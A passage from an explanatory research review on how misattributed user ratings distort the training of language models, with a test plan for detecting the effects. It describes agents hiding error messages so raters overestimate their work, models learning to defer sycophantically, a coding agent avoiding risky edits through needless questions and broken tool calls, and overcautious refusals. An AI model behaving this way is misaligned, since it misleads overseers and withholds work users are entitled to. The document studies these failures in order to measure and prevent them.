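As with random misclicks, the gap between two answers shrinks but their order stays the same. With *ρ*⁻ = 0.3 and *ρ*⁺ = 0.1, a gap of 20 points becomes 12. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training on such ratings still improves on the starting model, as long as the two error rates sum to less than 1. But it levels off at a lower success rate than training on clean ratings, no matter how long it runs. When blame depends only on the request, training therefore still moves the model in the right direction, but the training signal weakens most on the requests where users err most.

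### Ratings from old conversations

Developers who train on logs use ratings of answers that an earlier version of the model wrote. The cancellation then fails because the mix of answers in the log no longer matches the mix the current model produces.

Suppose the old model gave answer A four times out of five and answer B once, while the current model is equally likely to give either. The answers are equally good, but users rate every one −1 because of their own mistakes. In training, each thumbs-down on A makes A less likely, and each one on B makes A more likely by the same amount. The old model's log has four times as many thumbs-downs on A as on B, so training moves the current model away from A only because the old model gave it more often.

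In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, subtracting a constant from every logged rating pushes a model away from the logged behaviour, and adding one pulls it towards that behaviour. Neither change has any effect on average while the model behaves exactly as it did when it produced the logged answers. With constant blame, though, this starting point is unstable, because once the model drifts, the blame pushes it further in the same direction. Le Roux and colleagues also show that, without safeguards, negative ratings can drive the probability of a logged answer towards zero and eventually ruin the model.

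*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for training on thumbs ratings. During training, the method also learns a typical rating for each prompt and subtracts it from the actual ratings. Blame that depends only on the prompt is part of the typical rating, so subtracting it removes that blame. The method did better than KTO, which assumes that the corresponding quantity is the same for every prompt. But live logs usually have one answer per prompt, so the method has to estimate the typical rating from similar prompts, and any error in the estimate biases training again.

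Reweighting each logged answer by how likely the current model is to give it also removes the bias, but this rarely helps with language models. The weight for a long answer is the product of one ratio per token, so its variance typically grows exponentially with length, as Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*.

Logs can also make a useful habit look harmful. Suppose half of all requests are messy and half are clear. Users give a thumbs-down to 50% of conversations that start with a messy request and 10% of those that start with a clear one, whether or not the agent asks a question. The agent sensibly asks about 80% of the messy requests and 20% of the clear ones. Conversations with a question then get a thumbs-down 42% of the time, and those without one 18%. A reward model that can't recognise messy requests will learn that questions annoy users, although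 in this example questions don't affect the ratings.

### Blame that a different answer would avoid

Comparing answers to the same request offers no protection when the answer itself changes the chance of blame. The difference between two ratings is then

$$R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2) = \big[q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)\big]-\big[b(x,y_1)-b(x,y_2)\big]$$

Even if *y*₁ is the better answer, training will favour *y*₂ whenever the blame *y*₂ avoids outweighs its loss in quality. In the shop example, faithfully editing `ledger.py` leads to a crash. The model could have avoided the crash by asking for confirmation, offering a vague outline or declining the job.

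An answer might also shift blame without preventing any failures. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking story, people blamed the AI less when the user had chosen the means. If ratings follow stated blame, an agent that makes the user approve every step could earn better ratings while failing just as often.

Suppose a model receives a request and can either act on it immediately or ask a question first. With probability *u*, the request contains a user error that will ruin the result. Otherwise, acting succeeds 90% of the time. Success scores +1 and failure −1. Asking always removes the user's error, but lowers the score by 0.2 because the user has to read and answer the question.

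A request without a user error has an average score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if the model acts. Including the requests that do contain one, the average for acting is

$$-u + 0.8(1-u) = 0.8 - 1.8u$$

How often the model learns to ask depends on how the developer scores the question.

**The question earns the later outcome.** After the question, the model succeeds 90% of the time, so asking is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model should ask when

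$$0.6 > 0.8 - 1.8u \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u > \tfrac{0.2}{1.8} = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

**The question earns 0 whatever follows.** The model now asks only when acting has a negative average score:

$$0 > 0.8 - 1.8u \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u > \tfrac{0.8}{1.8} = \tfrac{4}{9}$$

**User-caused failures score 0.** The developer gives the question its later outcome but excuses the model whenever the user's error ruined the result. Acting is then worth 0.8(1 − *u*), and the model asks when

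$$0.6 > 0.8 - 0.8u \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u > \tfrac{0.2}{0.8} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If a ruined result is equally bad for the user whoever caused it, 1/9 is the right threshold. It agrees with the earlier rule that a model should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*. Here, the chance of an error (*p*) is *u*, the loss an answer would prevent (*L*) is 1.8, and the burden of the question (*c*) is 0.2.

At *u* = 20%, a model with the correct threshold asks a clarifying question and succeeds 90% of the time, while models trained under the other two rules go ahead without asking and succeed 72% of the time. Scoring questions as zero is realistic because Meta's chat users often left clarifying questions unrated.

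Small changes to the scoring can also produce too many questions, or none at all:

| Scoring rule | Acting | Asking | The model asks when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users react twice as strongly to failures they caused (−2) | 0.8 − 2.8*u* | 0.6 | *u* > 1/14 |
| Users excuse the model's own failures after a question (0) | 0.8 − 1.8*u* | 0.7 | *u* > 1/18 |
| Ratings leave out the burden of answering | 0.8 − 1.8*u* | 0.8 | *u* > 0 |
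| The developer deletes user-caused failures before training a reward model | 0.8 | 0.6 | Never |

Misattributed ratings can push a model towards or away from asking questions, depending on the error. Users push it towards needless questions when they blame it too much for acting, or excuse it for anything that happens after it asks a question. They push it away from asking when they ignore the benefit of its questions.

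The case in which the developer excuses user-caused failures is the most awkward for anyone who wants fair ratings, because the rule that gives the right threshold still gives the model −1 for those failures. Removing that penalty raises the threshold for asking a question from 11% to 25%, because the model then has less incentive to catch user errors.

If no question could have revealed the mistake, asking would be worth 0.6 − 1.8*u*, always 0.2 less than acting. The user's errors lower both scores equally, so the model learns to act. It also learns to act if a question would help but errors are rare. At *u* = 2%, acting is worth about 0.76 and asking 0.6, so an occasional unfair −1 doesn't make the model ask. Learning depends on what the model could have changed, not on who was at fault. This is why some methods compare the outcome with what a different answer would have produced.

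Misplaced blame can also affect how confident a model sounds. A model that learns its confidence from ratings learns the chance of a good rating, which user errors can push below the chance that its answer is right. If 20% of ratings flip at random, an answer that is certainly correct gets a good rating only 80% of the time. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, tested this using simulated feedback on two small language models that choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. On average, the models' confidence followed the distorted rate, and correcting for the known flip rate restored most of its lost accuracy. The same effect would make a chat model hedge.

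Discarding negative ratings because some may be unfair can make a model's confident answers less reliable. In one comparison on messages from bank customers, Yuan accepted only answers in which the model had at least 95% confidence. When the model was trained on positive ratings alone, 91.6% of its answers met this threshold, and 94.2% of those were correct. When it was trained on both kinds, 74.3% met the threshold, and 98.6% of those were correct. Training on the negative ratings had lowered the model's confidence where it was likely to be wrong. These ratings contained no false blame, so the comparison doesn't show how many unfair complaints a log can contain before it becomes better to discard all complaints.

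### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

Yielding to a mistaken user is another way to avoid a bad rating. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when optimising for a reward makes a model do this more. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. If *p* is the probability that the starting model agrees and *p*′ the probability after training, then

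$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *r* is the reward, and *β* is the strength of optimisation, meaning how much weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the starting model. *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*βr*) over the starting model's agreeing answers, *m*₀ is the average over its other answers, and *Z* is the average over all its answers. Agreement increases exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. For weak optimisation, this happens exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others.

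Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1 while every correction gets 0.5. Training raises agreement to 41% with *β* = 1 and to 76% with *β* = 4. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% with *β* = 4, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the model is nearly certain. Solid knowledge before preference training therefore gives some protection.

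Strong optimisation can reverse the effect, because *e*^(*βr*) gives great weight to the highest rewards. A few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can make the model agree more often, even if corrections score better on average.

The reward gap has to come from the people who compare answers. Shapira and colleagues show that, if these people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap depends on the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still earn a lower reward. Suppose agreement beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that it wins 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction and weak optimisation will reduce agreement.

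To see how common the harmful gap is, Shapira and colleagues added false beliefs to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, agreement rose on the prompts where the theory predicted a rise and fell on the others. Because the 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers were written on instruction, the 30–40% may not match the rate for answers a model gives without being told to agree or correct.

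User feedback may be especially prone to this bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because a rater who holds the mistaken belief in the prompt will probably think a correction is wrong. Product users nearly always rate answers to their own prompts. The conjecture is plausible, but they didn't test it.

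The timing of the rating probably matters too. If the shop developer insists that the rounding belongs in `ledger.py`, an agent that agrees may get a thumbs-up at first, and one that objects may get a thumbs-down. After the crash, the ratings could reverse, since the shop developer can blame the agent for agreeing. The theorem predicts how a reward gap will affect training, but the model's developer still has to measure whether users of their own product rate agreement or objection higher.

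If agreeing answers score too well, a developer can subtract a penalty from their reward. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 closes the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement also changes the trained model as little as possible. In practice, the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

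### Raters who see only part of what happened

Users often can't see enough to judge who caused a failure. An agent may run hundreds of commands in the background while the user sees only a summary and the final result. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse preference training when raters guess at what they can't see. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the raters, which may not be the best behaviour.

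Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a model that looks best to raters can differ from the one that is best. In deceptive inflation, the model causes raters to overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best model's, and looks better as a result. In overjustification, the model reduces the raters' underestimates but does worse work to achieve this. Lang and colleagues prove that if no behaviour is both the best and the best-looking, a model trained to look best must do at least one of these. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

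In one published example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics software and can hide error messages by redirecting them. A rater who sees no message doesn't know whether the agent skipped a step or hid a failure. Suppose, with invented scores, that the rater gives −5 for a visible error, 0 for a skipped step, and −6 for a hidden failure. If the rater believes a silent log means a hidden failure with probability *p*, the silent log gets −6*p*. Once an installation has failed, hiding the error therefore scores better than showing it whenever *p* is below 5/6. For example, a rater who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure would still give the silent log −4.8, which is better than the −5 for a visible error.

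In their example of overjustification, the rater is too suspicious. A successful installation normally produces no message, but this rater takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the work. The agent therefore learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched at the levels of suspicion the theory predicted, except in four cases in the second example.

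In the shop, deceptive inflation would mean that the agent suppresses the error in `ledger.py` so that the program keeps running with wrong accounts. The developer would see no crash and have no reason to complain. Overjustification would mean that after every routine edit, the developer has to read a long report proving that the agent followed instructions. Lang and colleagues also give mathematical examples in which the hidden factor is luck, and the trained agent hides bad luck and accepts a loss to reveal good luck. A user's hidden mistake is a kind of bad luck for the agent, so false blame could encourage both habits.

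Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the theory as an inequality: a worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from the raters' errors as it loses in real value. An answer meets this condition when the blame it avoids outweighs the quality it gives up.

Raters' assumptions about the model also matter. In a study with human participants, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour people preferred, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. A user who thinks an agent checks every file before editing it may therefore blame the agent for a mistake it had no way to see.

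Knowing what raters believe helps, but it isn't always enough. When Lang and colleagues built the simulated rater's beliefs into training, the agent found the best behaviour in three out of four cases, compared with none under the ordinary method, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the graphics example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so no number of ratings can show how much the rater minds the difference. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposes training the reward model only on what the rater saw. This keeps ratings from being applied to events the rater knew nothing about.

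Models may also learn to adjust to whoever is grading them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in reinforcement learning. The model's willingness to lie depended only slightly on its beliefs about its grader early in training, but much more late in training. If training on user ratings has a similar effect, a model could learn to hedge or defer only with users it expects to blame it.

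### How false credit preserves bad work

False credit almost never cancels when training compares answers, because a user repairs only the answers that need it. Suppose an answer works unaided with probability *g*, and the user repairs a faulty result with probability *h*. The final result is good with probability *g* + (1 − *g*)*h*, so for two answers with success rates *g*₁ and *g*₂, the gap that training sees is

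$$\big[g_1+(1-g_1)h\big]-\big[g_2+(1-g_2)h\big] = (1-h)(g_1-g_2)$$

If users repair 80% of faulty results, an agent that gets 90% of tasks right unaided ends up with 98% good results, and one that gets 60% right ends up with 92%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 6. The weaker agent's users have to repair 32% of tasks, compared with 8% for the stronger agent's, but a rating of the final result doesn't reflect that work. If the weaker agent also gains 10 points in its ratings for a friendlier tone, training will favour it.

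The effect is strongest for the faults that users repair most reliably. If developers always add a missing import by hand, *h* is 1 for that fault, and leaving out the import doesn't lower the agent's rating. The ratings therefore don't train the agent to include it, and with practice users may get quicker at the repair, which hides the fault even better.

Training on logs makes this worse. Le Roux and colleagues found that adding a constant to every rating pulls the model towards what it did before, and false credit raises the ratings of work that users repaired. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) describes earlier work in which some methods, given only positive rewards, learned to copy the logged actions instead of choosing the most valuable ones. The next version of the agent then produces more of the same work, which users repair and again credit to the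 agent.

A similar effect, known as the lazy agent problem, can occur when several agents are trained on a shared reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains that agents may grow complacent when they can't tell how much they contributed to the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, observed this in a pair of language-model agents that solved mathematics problems together. One planned the work and the other was supposed to carry it out, and both received the same reward for the final answer. During training, the second agent contributed less and less. It often returned a blank or a copy of the plan, and left nearly all the reasoning to its partner. The pair's accuracy was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, so the score gave little sign that the second agent was contributing so little.

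Besides the shared reward, the training method contributed to the problem by dividing each update by the number of turns, which gave each turn in a successful short conversation more weight than each turn in a successful long one. Removing that division reduced the problem but did not end it. When Zhang and colleagues also rewarded each step for its influence on later ones, and rewarded the second agent for restarting when its earlier work had misled it, accuracy rose to 78.4%. In that experiment, the partner doing the extra work was a model, and training could make it do more and more. A human partner may instead get tired of the repairs and stop using the agent, and therefore stop rating it.

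## Testing a trained model for learned deference and hedging

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, was trained on live users' reactions and learned to avoid blame by doing less work. Jackson and colleagues, who train it, base part of its reward on the edits it makes. Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to answer risky requests with clarifying questions instead of edits. The act-or-ask thresholds predict this behavior when questions score zero and a risky edit scores below zero on average.

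Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but under their original reward function, another question scored better than a risky edit however often Composer asked. Without a change, its editing rate would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the problem because they were monitoring that rate, and they changed the reward function to stabilise it. They don't describe the new function or estimate how many of the questions were unnecessary.

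The measures Cursor reports when it compares versions might not have revealed the problem. In a test on live users, an update to Composer 1.5 raised the persistence of its edits by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. An agent that attempts only safe edits could improve both measures while doing less.

Composer also learned to make broken tool calls, which are malformed instructions to read a file or run a command, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained a broken call, so Composer avoided a negative reward for these failures. Discarding one type of failure from the training data can therefore teach a model to fail in that way. Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples.

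Missing feedback worked against questions at Meta, whereas at Cursor it let the model avoid a penalty by asking one. Users in *CharacterFlywheel* often left the model's questions unrated, so the questions missed out on a reward and the thumbs predictor favoured long answers.

Meta's researchers also found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A predictor of user reactions could therefore score well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply. Replies from their twelfth model version scored higher on a reward model in 70.7% of comparisons, but users engaged with that version less. Meta recommends treating a win rate above 65% as a warning. It now uses the predictors of user reactions only to help rank candidate replies for training, not in direct reinforcement learning.

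The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 passed its tests because they, like its training, failed to account for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28. The model had begun to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions.

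Those user trials measured, among other things, the same thumbs ratings that the update had added to the training reward, so the ratings couldn't expose a fault that earns a thumbs-up. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems can block a release even when user trials look good.

These cases show that models learn from gaps in feedback, and that a developer needs measures other than the feedback to notice when this happens. None of them shows that false blame changed a model. Composer's loophole was in the reward function, Meta's loophole came from ratings that users never gave, and OpenAI had combined several changes, including one to the model's memory of users.

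### How models reply when users object

Users who wrongly blame a model often do so in the conversation, so the model's reply can directly show how much it defers. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to objections to their answers. The objections were written from templates in mild, medium and strong versions. They challenged things such as the facts, the evidence or the model's right to give advice, but added no new information.

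The models validated the user in 85% of replies by apologising, praising the objection or agreeing with part of it. But they kept their original claim in 65%. They softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%.

A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those replies, or about one in five overall, still gave the same answer. Apologies were nearly twice as common after strong objections (42%) as after mild ones (23%), although the strong versions made the same criticism in harsher words. An apology is therefore poor evidence that a model has changed its answer, and a test that records only whether the answer changed will miss the apology.

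About 96% of the original answers to factual questions were correct, so when the model apologized for one, it was usually accepting blame for a mistake it hadn't made. Alnasser and colleagues didn't establish whether the original explanations and advice were right, so some apologies for those may have been fair.

Models also responded to objections by passing authority to someone else, usually by telling the user to consult a professional. They did this in 57% of replies about health, 49% about legal and 33% about financial advice, but in only 6% of replies on questions of fact. Sending someone to a doctor is often right, so these rates alone don't show a fault. The model should also give whatever useful information it can, but the study's labels don't record whether it did.

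GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Size doesn't explain the difference, because leading models also differed from each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 yielded to the user 26 percentage points more often than average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim more often when users said the claim was factually wrong than when they objected in other ways, while DeepSeek 7B did the opposite. A developer who tests only one kind of objection could therefore misjudge a model.

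These finished models differed throughout their training, so comparing them shows what deference looks like and how to measure it, but not which part of the training produced it.

### Dislike of doubt and penalties for error

False blame might also make a model hedge, but the evidence on hedging is mixed. People and reward models tend to mark down expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and statements with added doubt −1.86. Human raters disliked doubt much less strongly. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

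Language models used as judges have shown the same bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a judge preferred the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to that model's answers, without changing their content, the figure fell to 22.8%.

Newer reward models still penalize expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader of a standard ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure" to otherwise identical answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it, the reverse of what a developer would want. Adding the phrase to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

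Penalties for error push the other way. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth more than abstaining when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With *λ* = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with *λ* = 10 when it is more than 91% likely.

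The trained models behaved roughly as the formula predicts. On logic puzzles, a model with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut wrong answers below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything. On harder mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but abstentions rose from almost none to 34%.

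False blame acts like a larger penalty if abstaining avoids it. Suppose that user errors ruin a share *u* of results however good the answer is, and that each one costs the model −*λ*. The model's chance of a good outcome falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *u*), so answering pays only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-u)}$$

If users ruin 20% of results, the threshold for *λ* = 1 rises from 50% to 62.5%. For *λ* = 5 it rises from 83% to 104%, so the model would do best never to answer, even when certain.

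Unlike abstaining, hedging gives the user an answer to act on, and that answer can fail and draw blame. Hedging protects the model only if raters penalize a hedged failure less than a plain one, but the reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests penalized it more. A model trained against such scores is more likely to avoid blame by asking questions, refusing or referring the user elsewhere than by wording its answers cautiously, and Composer's behavior fits this prediction.

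The tests of reward models score a text before anyone has acted on it, whereas a product user may rate an answer after the program has crashed. That user might rate an agent more kindly if it had warned of the risk. Live ratings could then encourage hedging even though ordinary comparisons discourage it, but none of these studies measured this effect.

### A test plan

To learn whether training on user feedback changed a model, a developer needs to run the same tests on the versions from just before and just after that training. A developer who tests only the final version can't tell whether a high rate of questions or apologies was there from the start. Intermediate versions are worth testing too. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the model with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at step 80 of training, but on only 10% by step 300.

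The tests should begin by planting the same error once in the user's input and once in the model's own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this design to measure how much worse models are at correcting themselves than at correcting users:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own turn}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

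The average for 14 open models was 64.5%. The error was identical in both places, so a model that corrected it only when it came from the user evidently had the knowledge to correct it.

In the shop, the tax on a $40 order at 8.25% is $3.30. The developer could give it as $3.20 in half of the runs, and the agent could make the same error in an earlier message in the other half. The same request would follow in every run, such as writing a test for the checkout page. Keeping the request the same matters because, in Tsui's design, moving the error from one party to the other also changes its position in the conversation.

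The developer should report both accuracies as well as the blind spot, because deference can shrink the blind spot without improving self-correction. Suppose that, before training, an agent recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own, which gives a blind spot of 65%. After training, it recovers from 50% of the user's errors and still 28% of its own. The blind spot has shrunk to 44% only because the agent corrects the user less often.

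Next, the test should offer the model both right and wrong corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines two suitable groups of cases, which give two rates:

$$\text{unsupported yielding}=\frac{\text{correct answers abandoned after an objection without evidence}}{\text{correct answers that received such an objection}}$$

$$\text{rational updating}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after relevant evidence}}{\text{wrong answers that received such evidence}}$$

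A good model has a low yielding rate, meaning it rarely accepts wrong corrections, and a high updating rate, meaning it usually accepts correct ones. Learned deference raises the yielding rate. If both rates fall, the model has become more resistant to all corrections, and a test that used only wrong corrections would show this as an improvement.

Models that resist users also tend to resist good information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models equal numbers of wrong suggestions on questions they had answered correctly and correct suggestions on questions they had answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from sources described as reliable, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Since half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the correct ones from sources described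 as reliable. Telling the models not to defer to users also made them accept fewer suggestions from these sources.

Reply length needs to stay the same between versions. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between correct answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected depended on how much a model could write before answering. An objection that contained no information could help a model find its own mistake if the model had room to reason. A new version that gives shorter replies might therefore seem more deferential only because it has less room to check its answers.

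To judge whether a model's clarifying questions are needed, the developer has to know which requests are truly ambiguous. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, determined this by removing details from clear task descriptions and running agents on the results several times. They classed a missing detail as critical if the agents always failed, and as benign if the agents reliably worked it out, since a question about it would have been needless. A third group of tasks fell in between, with outcomes that varied from run to run.

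The agents could then question a simulated user who knew the missing details. On one set of 100 tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but asking raised both models' success rates by 32 points, so GPT-5.2 seems to have asked many questions it didn't need. Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% of runs and gained 21 points, so it probably asked too few. On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, but it succeeded on 79% of tasks without help, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2, so a low rate of questions can mean that an agent is good at finding things out itself.

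The important measure is therefore the difference between how often the agent asks about critical gaps and how often it asks about benign ones. Suppose these rates are 80% and 20% before training. If training changes them to 90% and 70%, the agent has learned to ask needlessly, because the difference has shrunk from 60 points to 20. If they change to 30% and 5%, it has learned to guess.

The instructions about the user must also stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, but only 124 when they described a busy executive. Adapting to the user in this way is sensible, but a change in behaviour caused by new standard instructions in the product could be mistaken for an effect of training.

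Measuring the share of all assigned tasks that the agent finishes correctly would have revealed Composer's habit soonest. The developer should count refusals, handovers and broken tool calls as unfinished. Risky and routine tasks should be reported separately, because an agent that avoids blame will drop the risky ones first and the overall average may barely change.

A test of apologies should include failures the model caused, failures the user caused, and complaints about correct work. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes how chatbots produce stock apologies in almost any setting, such as one for "any inconvenience" when a Llama model couldn't provide links to its sources. Labellers should therefore separate sympathy ("I'm sorry the program crashed") from an admission of fault ("my mistake"). Only an admission of fault for an error the model didn't make is clearly unwarranted. In the original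 shop example, an agent that says it should have known the right file has accepted false blame and may lead the developer to repeat the mistake.

A developer can test for excessive hedging by measuring calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The developer asks for a probability with each answer and subtracts the average probability from the share of answers that are correct. If the probabilities average 65% and 85% of the answers are correct, the model is underconfident by 20 points. For doubt expressed in words, the developer can compare the accuracy of hedged and plain answers. If 92% of the hedged answers and 94% of the plain ones are correct, the hedges barely help the user judge which answers are reliable.

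| Fault | How it would show after training |
|---|---|
| Deference to users' errors | The model corrects planted errors less often when they are the user's |
| Yielding to objections | It abandons more correct answers without new evidence |
| Stubbornness | It yields less, but also accepts fewer well-supported corrections |
| Needless questions | It asks more about benign gaps, with little gain in success |
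| Guessing | It asks less about critical gaps and fails more of those tasks |
| Avoiding work | It finishes fewer risky tasks, with more refusals, handovers or broken tool calls |
| Accepting false blame | It admits fault more often for errors it didn't make |
| Hedging | Its stated confidence falls further below its accuracy, or its hedges stop separating weak answers from strong ones |

Small changes take many runs to detect. For a rate near *p*, the number of independent runs that each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* is roughly

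$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Detecting a rise in needless questions from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 runs of each version. Repeating a few tasks hundreds of times wouldn't be enough, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

### Whether false blame is the cause

A clear change in behaviour after training on user feedback doesn't show that false blame caused it. Much of the behaviour may come from demonstrations, the example answers that a model learns to imitate before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Its three tests covered yielding to objections, agreeing with users' opinions, and sparing users' feelings in personal advice.

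After learning from demonstrations, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In Tülu 3, it lowered the rate at which the model yielded to objections from 50.9% to 45.1%. The largest later increase came from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, which needs no raters. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after this stage.

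This is strong evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but it is less informative about false blame. The preference stage in these models used fixed sets of comparisons, not ratings from people whose work had just failed. Two of the three tests also concern opinions and personal advice, where no task fails.

Models may also correct users' errors but miss their own because their training data contains too few examples of self-correction. Tsui counted words that mark a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in the data used to train models without extended reasoning, and found that the typical example contained none. Training on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced the blind spot for a model's own errors by 76%.

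Conversation history can spread a habit in a similar way. Meta's researchers removed every emoji from replies before their reward model scored them, so that emojis couldn't raise the score. The chat model's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns. If old conversations are full of apologies, training on them might spread apologies even if the ratings are fair.

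Raters' preference for agreeable replies is another possible cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people in three large datasets preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often came from cases where agreement was right.

However, the bias was large in some cases. For moral or personal claims that were wrong, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users compare models, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where recruited raters from five countries compare them. The kind of rater and the instructions therefore matter, and a developer can't assume that its own users resemble either group.

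Written grading rules can have the same effect without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model with a language model as the judge. They picked 20 values likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness. For each value, they trained one copy using rules that favoured it and another using rules that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copy trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often in all 20 pairs, by 2.95 points on average. The rules for supportiveness, which penalised challenges to the user's position, had the largest effect, at 5.98 points.

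Safety rules can also produce refusals and referrals. Meta's chat models wrongly refused more than 30% of harmless requests in one set of test conversations around the fifth and sixth versions. Meta's researchers attribute such swings in refusal rates to overcautious safety training. Rules about professional advice could also explain the high referral rates in health and legal advice, though Alnasser and colleagues didn't test the cause.

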